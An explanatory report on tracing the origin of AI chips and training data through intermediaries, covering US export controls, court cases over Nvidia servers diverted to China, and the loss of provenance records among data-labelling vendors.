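# Verifying the origin of AI training data and AI hardware where enforcement is weak

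## What has to be verified, and who keeps the records

Provenance is the history of a dataset or device: where it came from, who held it, and on what terms. In artificial intelligence, it matters for training data, the text, images, recordings and human judgements used to build a model, and for AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run models. Both can pass through many hands and across several borders before anyone uses them, and people may later need to trace that history. A judge in a copyright suit has to find out whether a developer had the plaintiff's work. A company buying a speech dataset wants to know whether the speakers agreed to the sale. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has had to find out whether advanced chips shipped to one country have gone on to another.

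Few of the people who check origin can watch the goods move, so they work from the chain of custody, which is the sequence of holders from origin to final user, with the record made at each hand-over. Many holders are intermediaries between the source and the final user: distributors, resellers, brokers, labelling vendors and data brokers. An intermediary often writes the record that a checker later relies on, and it earns money only if the deal goes through. It may also work in a weakly governed jurisdiction, where nobody enforces the relevant rule because there is no law, capacity or will to do so.

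### From chip designer to rented computing time

The hardware chain starts with a designer, usually Nvidia, which has about 90% of the market for chips that train and run AI models, according to The Standard's *Singapore in damage control after Nvidia scandal exposes China loophole*. A separate company, the foundry, manufactures the chip. The record at this stage is the designer's description of the chip's performance, which determines whether export rules apply to the chip. The foundry is the obvious party to check this description, but often cannot. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) explained in a rule on foundries that a designer trying to evade controls may understate what a chip can do, that the contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the design file, and that performance is hard to judge even with the file. BIS therefore preferred to use the generation of the manufacturing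 process and the number of transistors, which a foundry can confirm itself or with the firm that packages the chip.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three routes by which the chips then reach customers. Some customers buy from the designer, some from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, which install the chips in servers, and others through distributors and resellers. The few big distributors rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are small firms scattered around the world. This makes the chain harder to monitor closer to the end customer, where diversion (sending controlled goods to a user or place other than the one declared) is most likely to go unnoticed.

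Each sale produces a purchase order and a commercial invoice. Before a shipment leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the details electronically with the government and receives a transaction number as proof. An air waybill or bill of lading travels with the goods, describing the contents and naming the parties, and the destination warehouse writes a receiving report. The buyer also signs an end-user statement declaring who will use the goods, where and for what. Unlike the other documents, which record a transaction, this statement describes future use, so there is nothing to check it against when the buyer signs it.

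BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can see the export filings, which the government does not publish. BIS also has the authority to examine an exporter's commercial papers, though Avellar and Grunewald find it unclear how systematically it does so. Once the goods belong to a foreign reseller, a checker needs that firm's books and perhaps a visit to its premises, which may be impractical without an agreement between the two governments. Avellar and Grunewald rate tracing export documents as low in effectiveness. People can forge papers or hide behind obscure company structures, so tracing alone would catch only diverters of low to moderate sophistication.

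Even an accurate invoice can mislead, because it identifies the buyer and the goods may be shipped somewhere else. Singapore accounted for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year covered by a February 2025 filing, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. But Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), put physical deliveries into the country at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. Companies in Singapore had paid for the remaining goods, which were delivered elsewhere.

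The useful record at a data centre is an inventory log showing which serial numbers are in which rack. US record-keeping rules do not generally require one, except from a class of pre-approved data centres, which must also report twice a year. For other data centres, BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show what was shipped over time but not what is in the building today.

Serial numbers are still useful. People News' *技嘉GB300捲流向中國疑雲* describes one that turned up in November 2026 in the loan papers of a Shanghai firm that had borrowed 96 million yuan against AI equipment. It belonged to a sample server that the Taiwanese builder Gigabyte had shipped, with permits, to a customer in Malaysia about a year earlier. Gigabyte said the export was lawful and began asking its customer where the machine had gone. The evidence came from loan papers rather than export documents, and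 the borrower had good reason to describe its collateral accurately to the bank.

The last link is remote access, the renting of computing time on chips in another country without moving them. No customs filing or waybill arises, because nothing crosses a border except data. What remains is a contract, a customer account and the cloud provider's word. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau suggests that a supplier ask the provider for a written assurance that it is not renting advanced chips to parties with headquarters in China for the training of AI models. The supplier has little means of testing that assurance, since the provider alone sees who logs in. (A US rule of November 2026 now requires data centres worldwide to hold a licence before they rent out large volumes of such computing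 power to Chinese companies.)

### From a person or a website to a trained model

Training data starts with a person who records a sentence or takes a photograph, or with a website that publishes a page. A collector who recruits contributors records their consent on a form, while one who copies web pages has at best a licence or the site's terms of use. The contributor could confirm the consent form, but the collector keeps it, and later buyers seldom see it because it contains names and signatures. A labelling vendor then pays workers to transcribe, sort or rate the material. The vendor and its client can read the contract for this work, but the workers' own subcontractors may not match its terms. An aggregator combines the result with other collections and publishes or sells the bundle with a licence and a dataset description, which briefly explains what the bundle contains and where it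 came from. Anyone can read that description, but only someone with the earlier records can check it. Finally, a model developer trains on the bundle. Its internal records show what data it used, but outsiders see only what it chooses or has to disclose, such as the training-data summary that the EU AI Act requires from makers of general-purpose models.

These records are poor even where nobody is trying to deceive. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken*, describe an industry that routinely bundles data without tracking its original sources, its creators' intentions, its licence or even its basic composition. The loss is worst in "datasets of datasets", which combine hundreds of earlier collections. Their compilers have no standard place to put the original information, so they often drop it. Even when the licence is recorded,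 developers frequently use the smaller, hand-made datasets for refining a model in ways it forbids. At the time, the makers of ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 did not disclose even basic information about their training data.

Problems in training data can surface late. LAION-5B was among the most widely used datasets for training image generators before reports of thousands of child sexual abuse images in it led to its removal from the hosting site Hugging Face. By then developers had trained on it, and Longpre and colleagues note that methods for making a finished model "unlearn" data are unreliable. A check before training is therefore more useful than one after. Knowing where data came from also matters in court, because copyright infringement in the United States depends partly on whether the defendant had access to the work, and a developer that has mixed and repackaged its sources may not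 know whether it did.

Verifying the origin of data depends even more on paperwork than verifying the origin of hardware does. A server has a serial number and can be in only one place, so if one that should be in Malaysia is in Shanghai, an inspector who goes to Malaysia has some chance of noticing that it is missing. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, and the copy looks the same whether or not the copier had permission. Inspecting a recording, for example, can't show whether the speaker signed a consent form.

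Each holder of AI training data or hardware tends to vouch for its origin by repeating what the previous holder said. The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls* describes the same problem with ordinary goods. When authorities in Singapore and nearby countries stepped up their checks on declarations of origin, some exporters that had relied on their vendors' declarations could not substantiate their own.

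### No law, no capacity, no will

A rule can go unenforced in a place for three quite different reasons, and an orderly, well-run state can supply any of them.

Sometimes there is no law to enforce. According to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was not a crime in Taiwan as of October 2026, although the government planned to make it one. Prosecutors pursuing an alleged scheme with false end-user papers therefore had to bring charges such as forgery. Singapore investigates breaches of its own laws and leaves other countries to enforce their own export controls, the minister said in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries' export controls* (2026). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) explained that Singapore gives legal force only to controls agreed multilaterally, because some 200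 states could each issue their own.

Even the United States falls short on capacity. Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS as struggling with a relatively small budget and outdated technology, and doubt that the $450 million requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. Governments can also lack information. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country did not fully know where chips ended up and that the US had not supplied everything Singapore had asked for, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

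A lack of will to enforce the rules is harder to prove, because officials rarely announce it. The nearest thing to a clear case is again American. Since 2023, US rules have required a licence for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China, even when the buyer's premises are elsewhere. According to The Star's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026), the Trump administration did not enforce this requirement for about a year, until BIS issued guidance saying that it would. Nobody knows how many chips were shipped in that time, though one industry source guessed hundreds of thousands. BIS presented the guidance as a clarification of existing rules, which suggests that the will to enforce was lacking, since the law already applied.

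The remedy therefore depends on why enforcement is weak. More inspectors will help only if a law prohibits the conduct, and a new law will do little if the agency lacks the staff to enforce the existing one.

### US chip controls, October 2022 to December 2025

Most of the hardware evidence concerns US export controls on chips, which have changed often, so whether a shipment was diversion depends on its date as well as its destination. On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for exports to China of chips above a set level of performance, including chips made abroad with US technology. In October 2023 it tightened the threshold, having learned that some chips outside the controls could train models nearly as well, and required licences for more groups of countries. In December 2024 it added controls on certain chip-making equipment and on certain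 high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide licence requirement, but it announced the framework's withdrawal on 13 May, two days before enforcement was to begin (A&O Shearman, *AI diffusion rule rescinded*). According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, this returned the controls to where they had stood in December 2024, with sales open to many destinations and strict limits for China and certain others. A rule of September 2025 extended restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted companies, but BIS suspended it for a year in November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second-best AI chip, to China in return for a payment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs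 on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

### What a seller has to know

Suppose a server builder sells to a reseller, and the reseller ships the machines to a forbidden buyer. The reseller has broken US law even if it is a foreign firm, because the controls still apply to the goods after they are sold abroad, though punishing it may require an extradition. The server builder has broken the law only if it had "knowledge", because the regulations forbid the original seller from going ahead with its own sale while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

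Knowledge here includes awareness of a "high probability" as well as certainty, according to the definition quoted by Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University blog. An investigator may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sets out a procedure for applying this standard. The seller looks for red flags, meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper user, use or destination. If it finds one, it must inquire, and it may sell if the answer explains the abnormality. Otherwise, it should refuse the order or put the facts before BIS, since going ahead risks a finding that it knew. The seller may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. What one employee knows can count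 as the firm's knowledge.

Standard examples of red flags include a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers, a customer declining routine installation, and a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. Another is an order whose ultimate owner is uncertain, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists advanced computing items among the goods for which a seller would typically have that information. The May 2025 guidance adds red flags specific to AI chips: the customer never received such chips before October 2022, the customer gives a residential address for an order too large for household use, or the data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it has ordered. For new customers, BIS also asks for an end-user certification and, as best practice, a site visit or an independent auditor.

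The rule is weakest when no red flag appears, because the seller then has no general duty to "go behind" the customer's account and may copy it into the documents it files with the government. A false end-user statement can thus become an official export record signed by an honest company. Because the lists of red flags are public, a careful diverter can avoid them by giving the shell company a website and a business history, accepting the installation visit, and renting a hall with enough electricity. The seller is therefore a reliable check mainly on clumsy buyers. Still, there is a case for the rule, since a duty to investigate every buyer would fall on thousands of harmless sales, and small exporters have no staff for it.

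Audits, registries and end-use controls have to cover the rest. In an audit, someone who didn't write the record compares it with what it describes, for example by counting servers or phoning the people named on consent forms. A registry is a central list of items, owners and locations. Anyone with access can check a claim against it and spot contradictions, such as a serial number declared in two countries at once. End-use controls make the sale conditional on a licence, an end-user statement and a know-your-customer check, in which the seller looks into who owns and controls the buyer and whether the order makes sense. Sometimes officials also carry out an end-use check, visiting before or after shipment to see whether the declaration is true.

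## Prosecutions: how restricted AI servers passed paper checks and inspections

Since 2025, prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought criminal cases over AI servers that allegedly went to someone other than the declared user. Their court papers contain the most detailed public account of how diverters get past an end-user statement, a company audit or a government visit. Only a few defendants have pleaded guilty or been sentenced, and the claims in the other cases remain allegations.

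### Super Micro and its Southeast Asian buyer

The largest case concerns Super Micro, the Californian server builder. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a March 2026 Manhattan indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and ran its business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The three allegedly used a Southeast Asian company, identified only as "Company-1", as a front to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 for customers in China. The servers held advanced Nvidia chips (the H100, H200 and B200), and nobody had a licence to send them to China.

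Liaw and Chang allegedly told Company-1's executives what to order. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the journey to China. The invoices and waybills for the route to Company-1's warehouse could be accurate, because a real company had bought the servers and received them, but the main lie was that Company-1 would use them itself.

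The $2.5 billion covers all sales to Company-1. The firmest figure for diversion is about $510 million, the value of the servers that allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The AI Diffusion Framework was due to introduce worldwide licensing on 15 May, which may explain the hurry. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* identifies the buyer as a Thai company and the final customer as Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving banned Nvidia hardware.

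Super Micro's compliance team became wary as Company-1's orders grew, and it put holds on shipments and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly agreed with Company-1's executives how to manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Asking for a lease was sensible, since a buyer with nowhere to put its servers probably won't use them. But a lease supplied by the buyer is another of the buyer's own claims, so the team would have had to ask the landlord to confirm it.

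In August 2025 Super Micro held an audit to count the servers. Prosecutors allege that the servers were in China by then, and that the conspirators had staged thousands of non-working replicas where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. The auditor was away from the site at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, according to TechRadar, and Sun sent photographs and videos of the falsely labeled replicas. The compliance team recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

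The figure may have been correct as a count of boxes, but Super Micro couldn't tell from a count whether these were the machines it had sold. The audit probably didn't cover everything either. In the Los Angeles case, 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. Even at twice that price, $2.5 billion would buy more than 4,000 servers.

BIS later told Super Micro that Company-1 was diverting its orders to China, TechRadar reports, and the Commerce Department arranged an end-use check for December 2025. On 18 December, the day before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the dummies, used a hair dryer to transfer labels and serial-number stickers to the dummies and their boxes, and repacked the dummies in Super Micro packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them. According to EconoTimes, Sun also posed as an assistant at the buyer's law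 firm and answered the inspectors' questions.

The stickers allegedly came from the real machines, Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters, so an inspector who compared them with Super Micro's sales records would have found a match. A serial number on a sticker no longer identifies a server once the sticker is removed. Asking for a few machines to be switched on would have exposed replicas that did not work.

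BIS put a hold on Company-1's shipments after the second inspection, according to TechRadar, so the dummies that satisfied the company's auditor probably did not convince the government. One important difference between the two checks is that BIS already believed Company-1 was diverting servers, while Chang had allegedly helped choose the person who carried out the company's audit.

### What has been admitted, and how Super Micro replied

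Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. EconoTimes, which dates the plea agreement to 12 November, reports that Sun must give information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Sentencing is set for September 2027.

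Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those counts but does not prove the case against the other two men. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, is free on a $5 million bond and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan, according to prosecutors, and remains a fugitive. If Sun testifies, Liaw's lawyers can point out that he has a reason to please the prosecution while he awaits sentence.

Super Micro is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. It put Liaw and Chang on leave and ended its relationship with Sun. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, later argued that the individuals had deceived the company too. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that in August 2026, after an independent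 review, Super Micro said its current senior management had not known of the scheme. The word "current" excludes Liaw, who was a senior vice president until the charges.

An outside lawyer named Rybicki told Fortune (2026) that there had obviously been "serious compliance failures" and that the company's compliance staff had apparently not detected the scheme. According to the indictment, the staff did suspect something and so held shipments and ordered audits, but they were opposed by people with more power in the company. One of these was Liaw, a director who wanted the customer's orders to go through. He had resigned all his positions some years earlier, after an internal investigation connected with the company's accounting. He returned as an adviser in 2021 and rejoined the board in December 2023 (Fortune, 2026).

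### Tampa: a property firm that sold no property

In one case, the declared buyer was Janford Realtor, a property company in Tampa, Florida. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that four people used it as a front from September 2023 to November 2025 to buy Nvidia chips and export them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They allegedly looked for Chinese customers first, then placed the orders through Janford and another American company (Fortune, 2025). About $3.89 million came by wire from China. The charges concern hundreds of chips and ten HP supercomputers (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*).

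Janford's name alone should have raised questions, and prosecutors say the company had never completed a property deal. Greg Kehoe, the US attorney, asked what "a realty company from Tampa" was doing sending such chips to Malaysia and Thailand, according to FOX 13 News' *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China*. The BIS lists of red flags describe almost exactly this kind of abnormality.

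But a know-your-customer check depends on the seller being willing to ask questions, and a seller who has joined the scheme won't ask them. One of the four defendants, Brian Raymond of Alabama, was allegedly a supplier of the chips, and received $2 million from Janford.

### Houston: chips labelled as adapters

In the Houston investigation, which officials call Operation Gatekeeper, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according to the U.S. Department of Justice (2025). More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

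Hao Global had been inactive until October 2024 and operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A check of the company register would still have found a ten-year-old business. Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips could not leave the United States without a licence, then travelled to North Carolina to inspect the first purchase and sent shipping papers that described the chips as "Computer Servers". The chips went to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. The written acknowledgement did not prevent the export, though it would have made it hard for Hsu to plead ignorance of the rule.

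Commerce agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025, but Hsu's purchases or attempted purchases continued until May. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth of chips reached China.

A related part of the investigation began in a warehouse in New Jersey. The BIS special agent Tyler Fox described it under oath in *Criminal Complaint* (2025). On 10 May 2025 agents received information about pallets of Nvidia chips bound for China. A representative of the logistics company that stored the pallets told agents that its client's orders gave their number, weight and dimensions but did not describe their contents. Two days later an undercover agent watched two men cover Nvidia's labels with new ones bearing the name "Sandkyan", apparently an invented brand. When the agent asked why, one of the men said it was for "export purposes".

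Once the agents knew what to look for, they searched the government's database of export filings. A shipping company in New York had been declaring exports of "adapter group", "adapter module" and "adapter board" since March. In each filing, it stated that the goods needed no licence, left the export-control classification blank and gave the destination as an air-freight facility near Toronto's airport. It listed the exporter as a Colorado company whose address was in a shared office, but nobody there had heard of the company.

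The filing system had accepted these declarations for two months without comparing them with the contents of the boxes, and "adapter" is not a suspicious word. The filings became useful as evidence only after someone who had seen the goods told investigators which exports to examine. An automatic search for blank classification fields might have found the same shipments, but probably many harmless ones too.

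The agents removed the goods, worth about $30.3 million. The people expecting them thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one offered $1 million for their return if inspectors could check them first. Six inspectors arrived on 27 May with an inventory that correctly listed 91 H200 baseboards, which are circuit boards carrying eight chips each, and other Nvidia equipment. It included photographs of the boards with their Sandkyan labels. The smugglers had described the goods to the government as "adapters", but they kept an accurate list for themselves so they could check that everything was there before they paid.

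Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia company with a Beijing parent, allegedly arranged the inspectors, agreed to keep them from mentioning China, and helped prepare a false story for BIS. Yuan reportedly told an employee not to put false labels on another batch of chips, for fear that the labels would look suspicious. The employee later cooperated with investigators, who quote extensively from the group's chat messages. A second defendant, Fanyue "Tom" Gong, allegedly hired the workers who changed the labels. A separate *Criminal Complaint* (2025) by the Commerce agent Christopher O'Neill sets out the charges of conspiracy and smuggling.

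In early June 2026 the judge in the Houston prosecution ordered the Justice Department to give the defence internal White House communications about President Trump's decision to allow some Nvidia sales to China. The judge had indicated that a refusal would justify dismissing the case, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). On 15 June the judge withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reported. A government that changes its export policy can thus make it harder to punish people who broke the earlier rules.

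### Los Angeles: valid papers at the port

In a Los Angeles case, the papers appeared valid when the servers left the country. Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, was arrested on 1 October 2026 over servers worth more than $300 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes the indictment, which alleges that Lui and others gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time. Freight forwarders there then allegedly sent the servers to buyers in China, including the government. The newspaper could not reach Lui for comment.

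The packing list for the 27 servers that cost $7.6 million showed them going from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. If the email is genuine, the official had written notice of the real destination while the American export record still listed Malaysia.

Prosecutors say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies based in Malaysia. A shipping company has no obvious use for AI servers, so comparing the declared users with the firms that paid might have raised doubts early on. Neither the packing list nor the export filing would have prompted that comparison. The alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, and the arrest came about two years later,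 by which point a buyer could have been using the servers for a long time.

### Singapore and Taiwan: prosecuting the lie to the seller

Prosecutors outside the United States have to charge an offence under their own law. Singapore, which does not enforce other countries' export controls, charged three men with fraud in February 2025 and at least one more person later, alleging that they made false statements to server suppliers about who the end users would be. The victim in such a case is the supplier, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the servers reached China. They must show what the supplier asked, what the buyer answered and why the answer was false, which requires the supplier's help.

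Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs disclosed on 13 November 2026 that it had also been investigating Super Micro, and complained of limited cooperation, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. The inquiry concerns possible false declarations in server purchases. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive to Singapore and had cooperated fully with American and Taiwanese officials.

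The Taiwanese case is closer to Super Micro's American one, because the alleged deception again included a site inspection. On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, of which 74 allegedly went to China. According to Focus Taiwan, the controls required a buyer to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document its end users and end uses, and promise not to resell. For any order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians also had to inspect the site.

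Two people at Flying Tiger Technology allegedly got the firm onto the whitelist to resell servers at a profit. The servers were supposed to go into a Chief Telecom data centre, which the defendants allegedly knew lacked the electricity and bandwidth for 130 servers. According to The Next Web (2026), two of the defendants, one of them a Super Micro employee, took colleagues to a data centre and hid from them that Flying Tiger had never leased enough space. One of the two then reported the inspection as complete, and Super Micro approved the sale.

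The visit took place before delivery, so the visitors only had to see a suitable building and no dummy servers were needed. The data centre was real, and most of the inspectors were apparently honest, but they did not have the lease, the one document that mattered, and they relied for the rest on a colleague who was in on the plan. The sales staff who inspected it also worked for a company that stood to gain from the order, so even the honest ones had no strong reason to look for problems.

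### Nvidia's answer

No prosecutor has charged Nvidia in these cases, and the company long treated large-scale smuggling as unlikely. As late as December 2025, it called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. When the Tampa charges became public, its spokesman John Rizzo said the company's export controls were rigorous and covered sales of older chips on the secondary market. He also argued that smuggled chips are a poor basis for a data centre, because data centres are complex and Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products.

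That argument is somewhat convincing for a buyer with a few dozen chips. It is less convincing for the alleged Super Micro scheme, in which complete servers left the manufacturer by the hundred. A large Chinese customer may well have engineers who can keep them running. Nvidia also has to know which machines are in the wrong place before it can refuse to repair them, and its sales records would have listed these in Southeast Asia.

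Nvidia has since removed more than half of its Asian customers from the whitelist, The Next Web reports, and on 30 November 2026 it announced a new compliance officer who will report to the chief executive and the board. A shorter whitelist gives Nvidia fewer buyers to examine, but it would not by itself have stopped Flying Tiger, which had obtained approval.

### Only the schemes that came to light

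All these cases involve schemes that were discovered. A scheme that worked perfectly would pass its audit, leave an end-user statement on file and produce no court papers. The cases therefore can't show what share of diversion the authorities detect. The published indictments might look much the same whether investigators caught nine schemes in ten or only one in ten.

The prosecuted cases are probably unusual in other ways. American prosecutors can most easily charge people they can arrest, and most of their defendants lived in the United States or had travelled there. Chang, who is in Taiwan, is still out of their reach. Schemes run wholly from abroad, with foreign bank accounts, are probably underrepresented in the court files. Very large schemes and careless ones are likely to be overrepresented, since each extra shipment or participant is another chance for someone to talk.

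A collection of indictments also makes paper checks look worse than they are, because when a seller refuses a doubtful order, there is usually no crime to prosecute and no public record. A single case can show that a method of deception is possible, such as moving serial-number stickers, but other kinds of evidence are needed to estimate how often it happens.

Some of the allegations in the indictments may not be proved in court. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five American cases, with some guilty pleas and judgments. It also mentions a ruling that excluded key evidence, but does not identify the case. Courts often exclude evidence because of how investigators obtained it, so the excluded evidence may have been accurate, but losing it can leave a true allegation unproved. The ruling is a reason for caution about all the cases still awaiting trial.

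Courts have handed down few sentences so far. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum for conspiring to break the export-control law is 20 years. Companies have paid large penalties over other goods. Applied Materials, which makes chip-making equipment, received a $252 million civil penalty in February 2026 for shipments worth half that (Fortune, 2026).

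In most of the server cases, someone who needed a sale approved supplied the false record, and the evidence against it came from sources that served another purpose, such as a bank, a warehouse camera or the smugglers' own stock list.

| Case | False record | Check that accepted it | What exposed it or contradicts it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, orders in 2024–25 | Company-1 as end user; false leases | Super Micro's approval of orders | BIS warning to Super Micro; the defendants' messages | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw denies the charges; Chang is a fugitive |
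| Super Micro, August 2025 | Photographs of dummies; count of 2,107 servers | Company audit | Prosecutors' account that the real servers had already left | As above |
| Super Micro, December 2025 | Moved serial-number stickers; false answers to officials | Apparently none, since BIS then held shipments | Surveillance video | As above |
| Tampa | Property firm as buyer | Sale by a supplier allegedly in the scheme | Bank transfers from China; no property business | Alleged |
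| Houston, Hsu | Chips described as "Computer Servers" | Supplier's sale; export papers | Bank transfers; shipment stopped in Atlanta | Guilty plea |
| Houston, New Jersey warehouse | "Adapters" under an invented brand | Electronic export filing | Tip; undercover agent; chat messages | Alleged |
| Los Angeles | Users in Malaysia and Singapore | Manufacturers' checks; export papers | Email to a Malaysian official; bank records | Alleged |
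| Singapore | False end users | Suppliers' end-user checks | Police investigation | Alleged |
| Taiwan | Report of a completed site inspection | Nvidia's whitelist; Super Micro's approval | Too little leased space at the data centre | Alleged |

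## Field reports: how the origin of training data is lost among intermediaries

The evidence of how training data records go wrong comes from workers who talked to reporters, researchers who pieced together lists of vendors, a Kenyan court case about consent, and AI companies that examined their own logs. Few criminal cases concern the origin of training data, so there is nothing comparable to the server indictments.

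### Annotators without a contract

In December 2025 the news site Rest of World reported on Kenyans, many of them students, who label video for Chinese AI companies. According to a summary by The Decoder, they work without contracts, in shifts of up to 12 hours, for as little as 700 Kenyan shillings (about $5.42). Recruiters organise the work in WhatsApp groups and pay through M-Pesa, a mobile-money service. American companies typically use formal outsourcing firms, while the Chinese ones rely on opaque networks like these.

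A contract would at least name an employer, and an auditor could ask the employer who the client was. An annotator without a contract has little more than a phone number and the name of a chat group. M-Pesa payments leave a record that could lead an investigator to whoever sent the money, but that person may be several steps from the company that trains on the labels. The company could insist on knowing who does its labelling, but it has little reason to ask as long as the labels are accurate.

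Kenyan law does not require anyone to keep better records. As of October 2025, the country had no law regulating data-annotation work (AFP, 2025). The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, was preparing a code of conduct for the major labelling platforms. The code might change what large platforms tell their workers, but it would hardly affect a recruiter who finds workers through a WhatsApp group.

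Formal outsourcing leaves more written records, though outsiders seldom see them. Firms that supply labour to the big technology companies often sign contracts limiting what they can say, according to an earlier Rest of World investigation summarised in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2025). In these cases, someone knows the client's name but has promised not to reveal it.

### Thirty vendors and five clients

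SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, tried to identify the vendors that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia with data work. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, its researcher Silva counted at least 30, using media reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications. Amazon appeared to use 18 of them, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Silva calls the list "likely incomplete", and a business database includes almost 500 companies in data collection and labelling. In 2025, Amazon, Google and Meta refused to disclose which annotation services they used.

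The counts for Amazon, Google and Microsoft add up to 48, but there are only 30 vendors, so many must work for more than one of these companies. Appen, an Australian data company, serves all the companies in the study except Google, according to Tech Policy Press. An annotator who knows the work comes from Appen therefore can't tell which company will use it. A vendor's address is also a poor guide to where the data was made. Twenty of the vendors have their headquarters in the United States, but many recruit worldwide, and much of the labour takes place in poorer countries.

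Clients also change vendors, sometimes abruptly. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, which had been getting about 30% of its revenue from Google. In 2025 Google announced that it would leave Scale AI, another large vendor, after Meta said it would buy 49% of Scale. The records of who did the work may stay with the old vendor, which may be cutting staff after losing the client. A developer that needs to trace a label several years later could find that nobody at the vendor remembers the project.

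The cloud companies are well placed to ask for better records, since they recommend labelling vendors to their customers. Amazon screens the vendors in its marketplace for cybersecurity, technology controls and signed employee non-disclosure agreements. Silva found no sign that it screens for working conditions. The non-disclosure requirement is a problem for tracing provenance, because it favours vendors whose workers can't talk about where the data came from.

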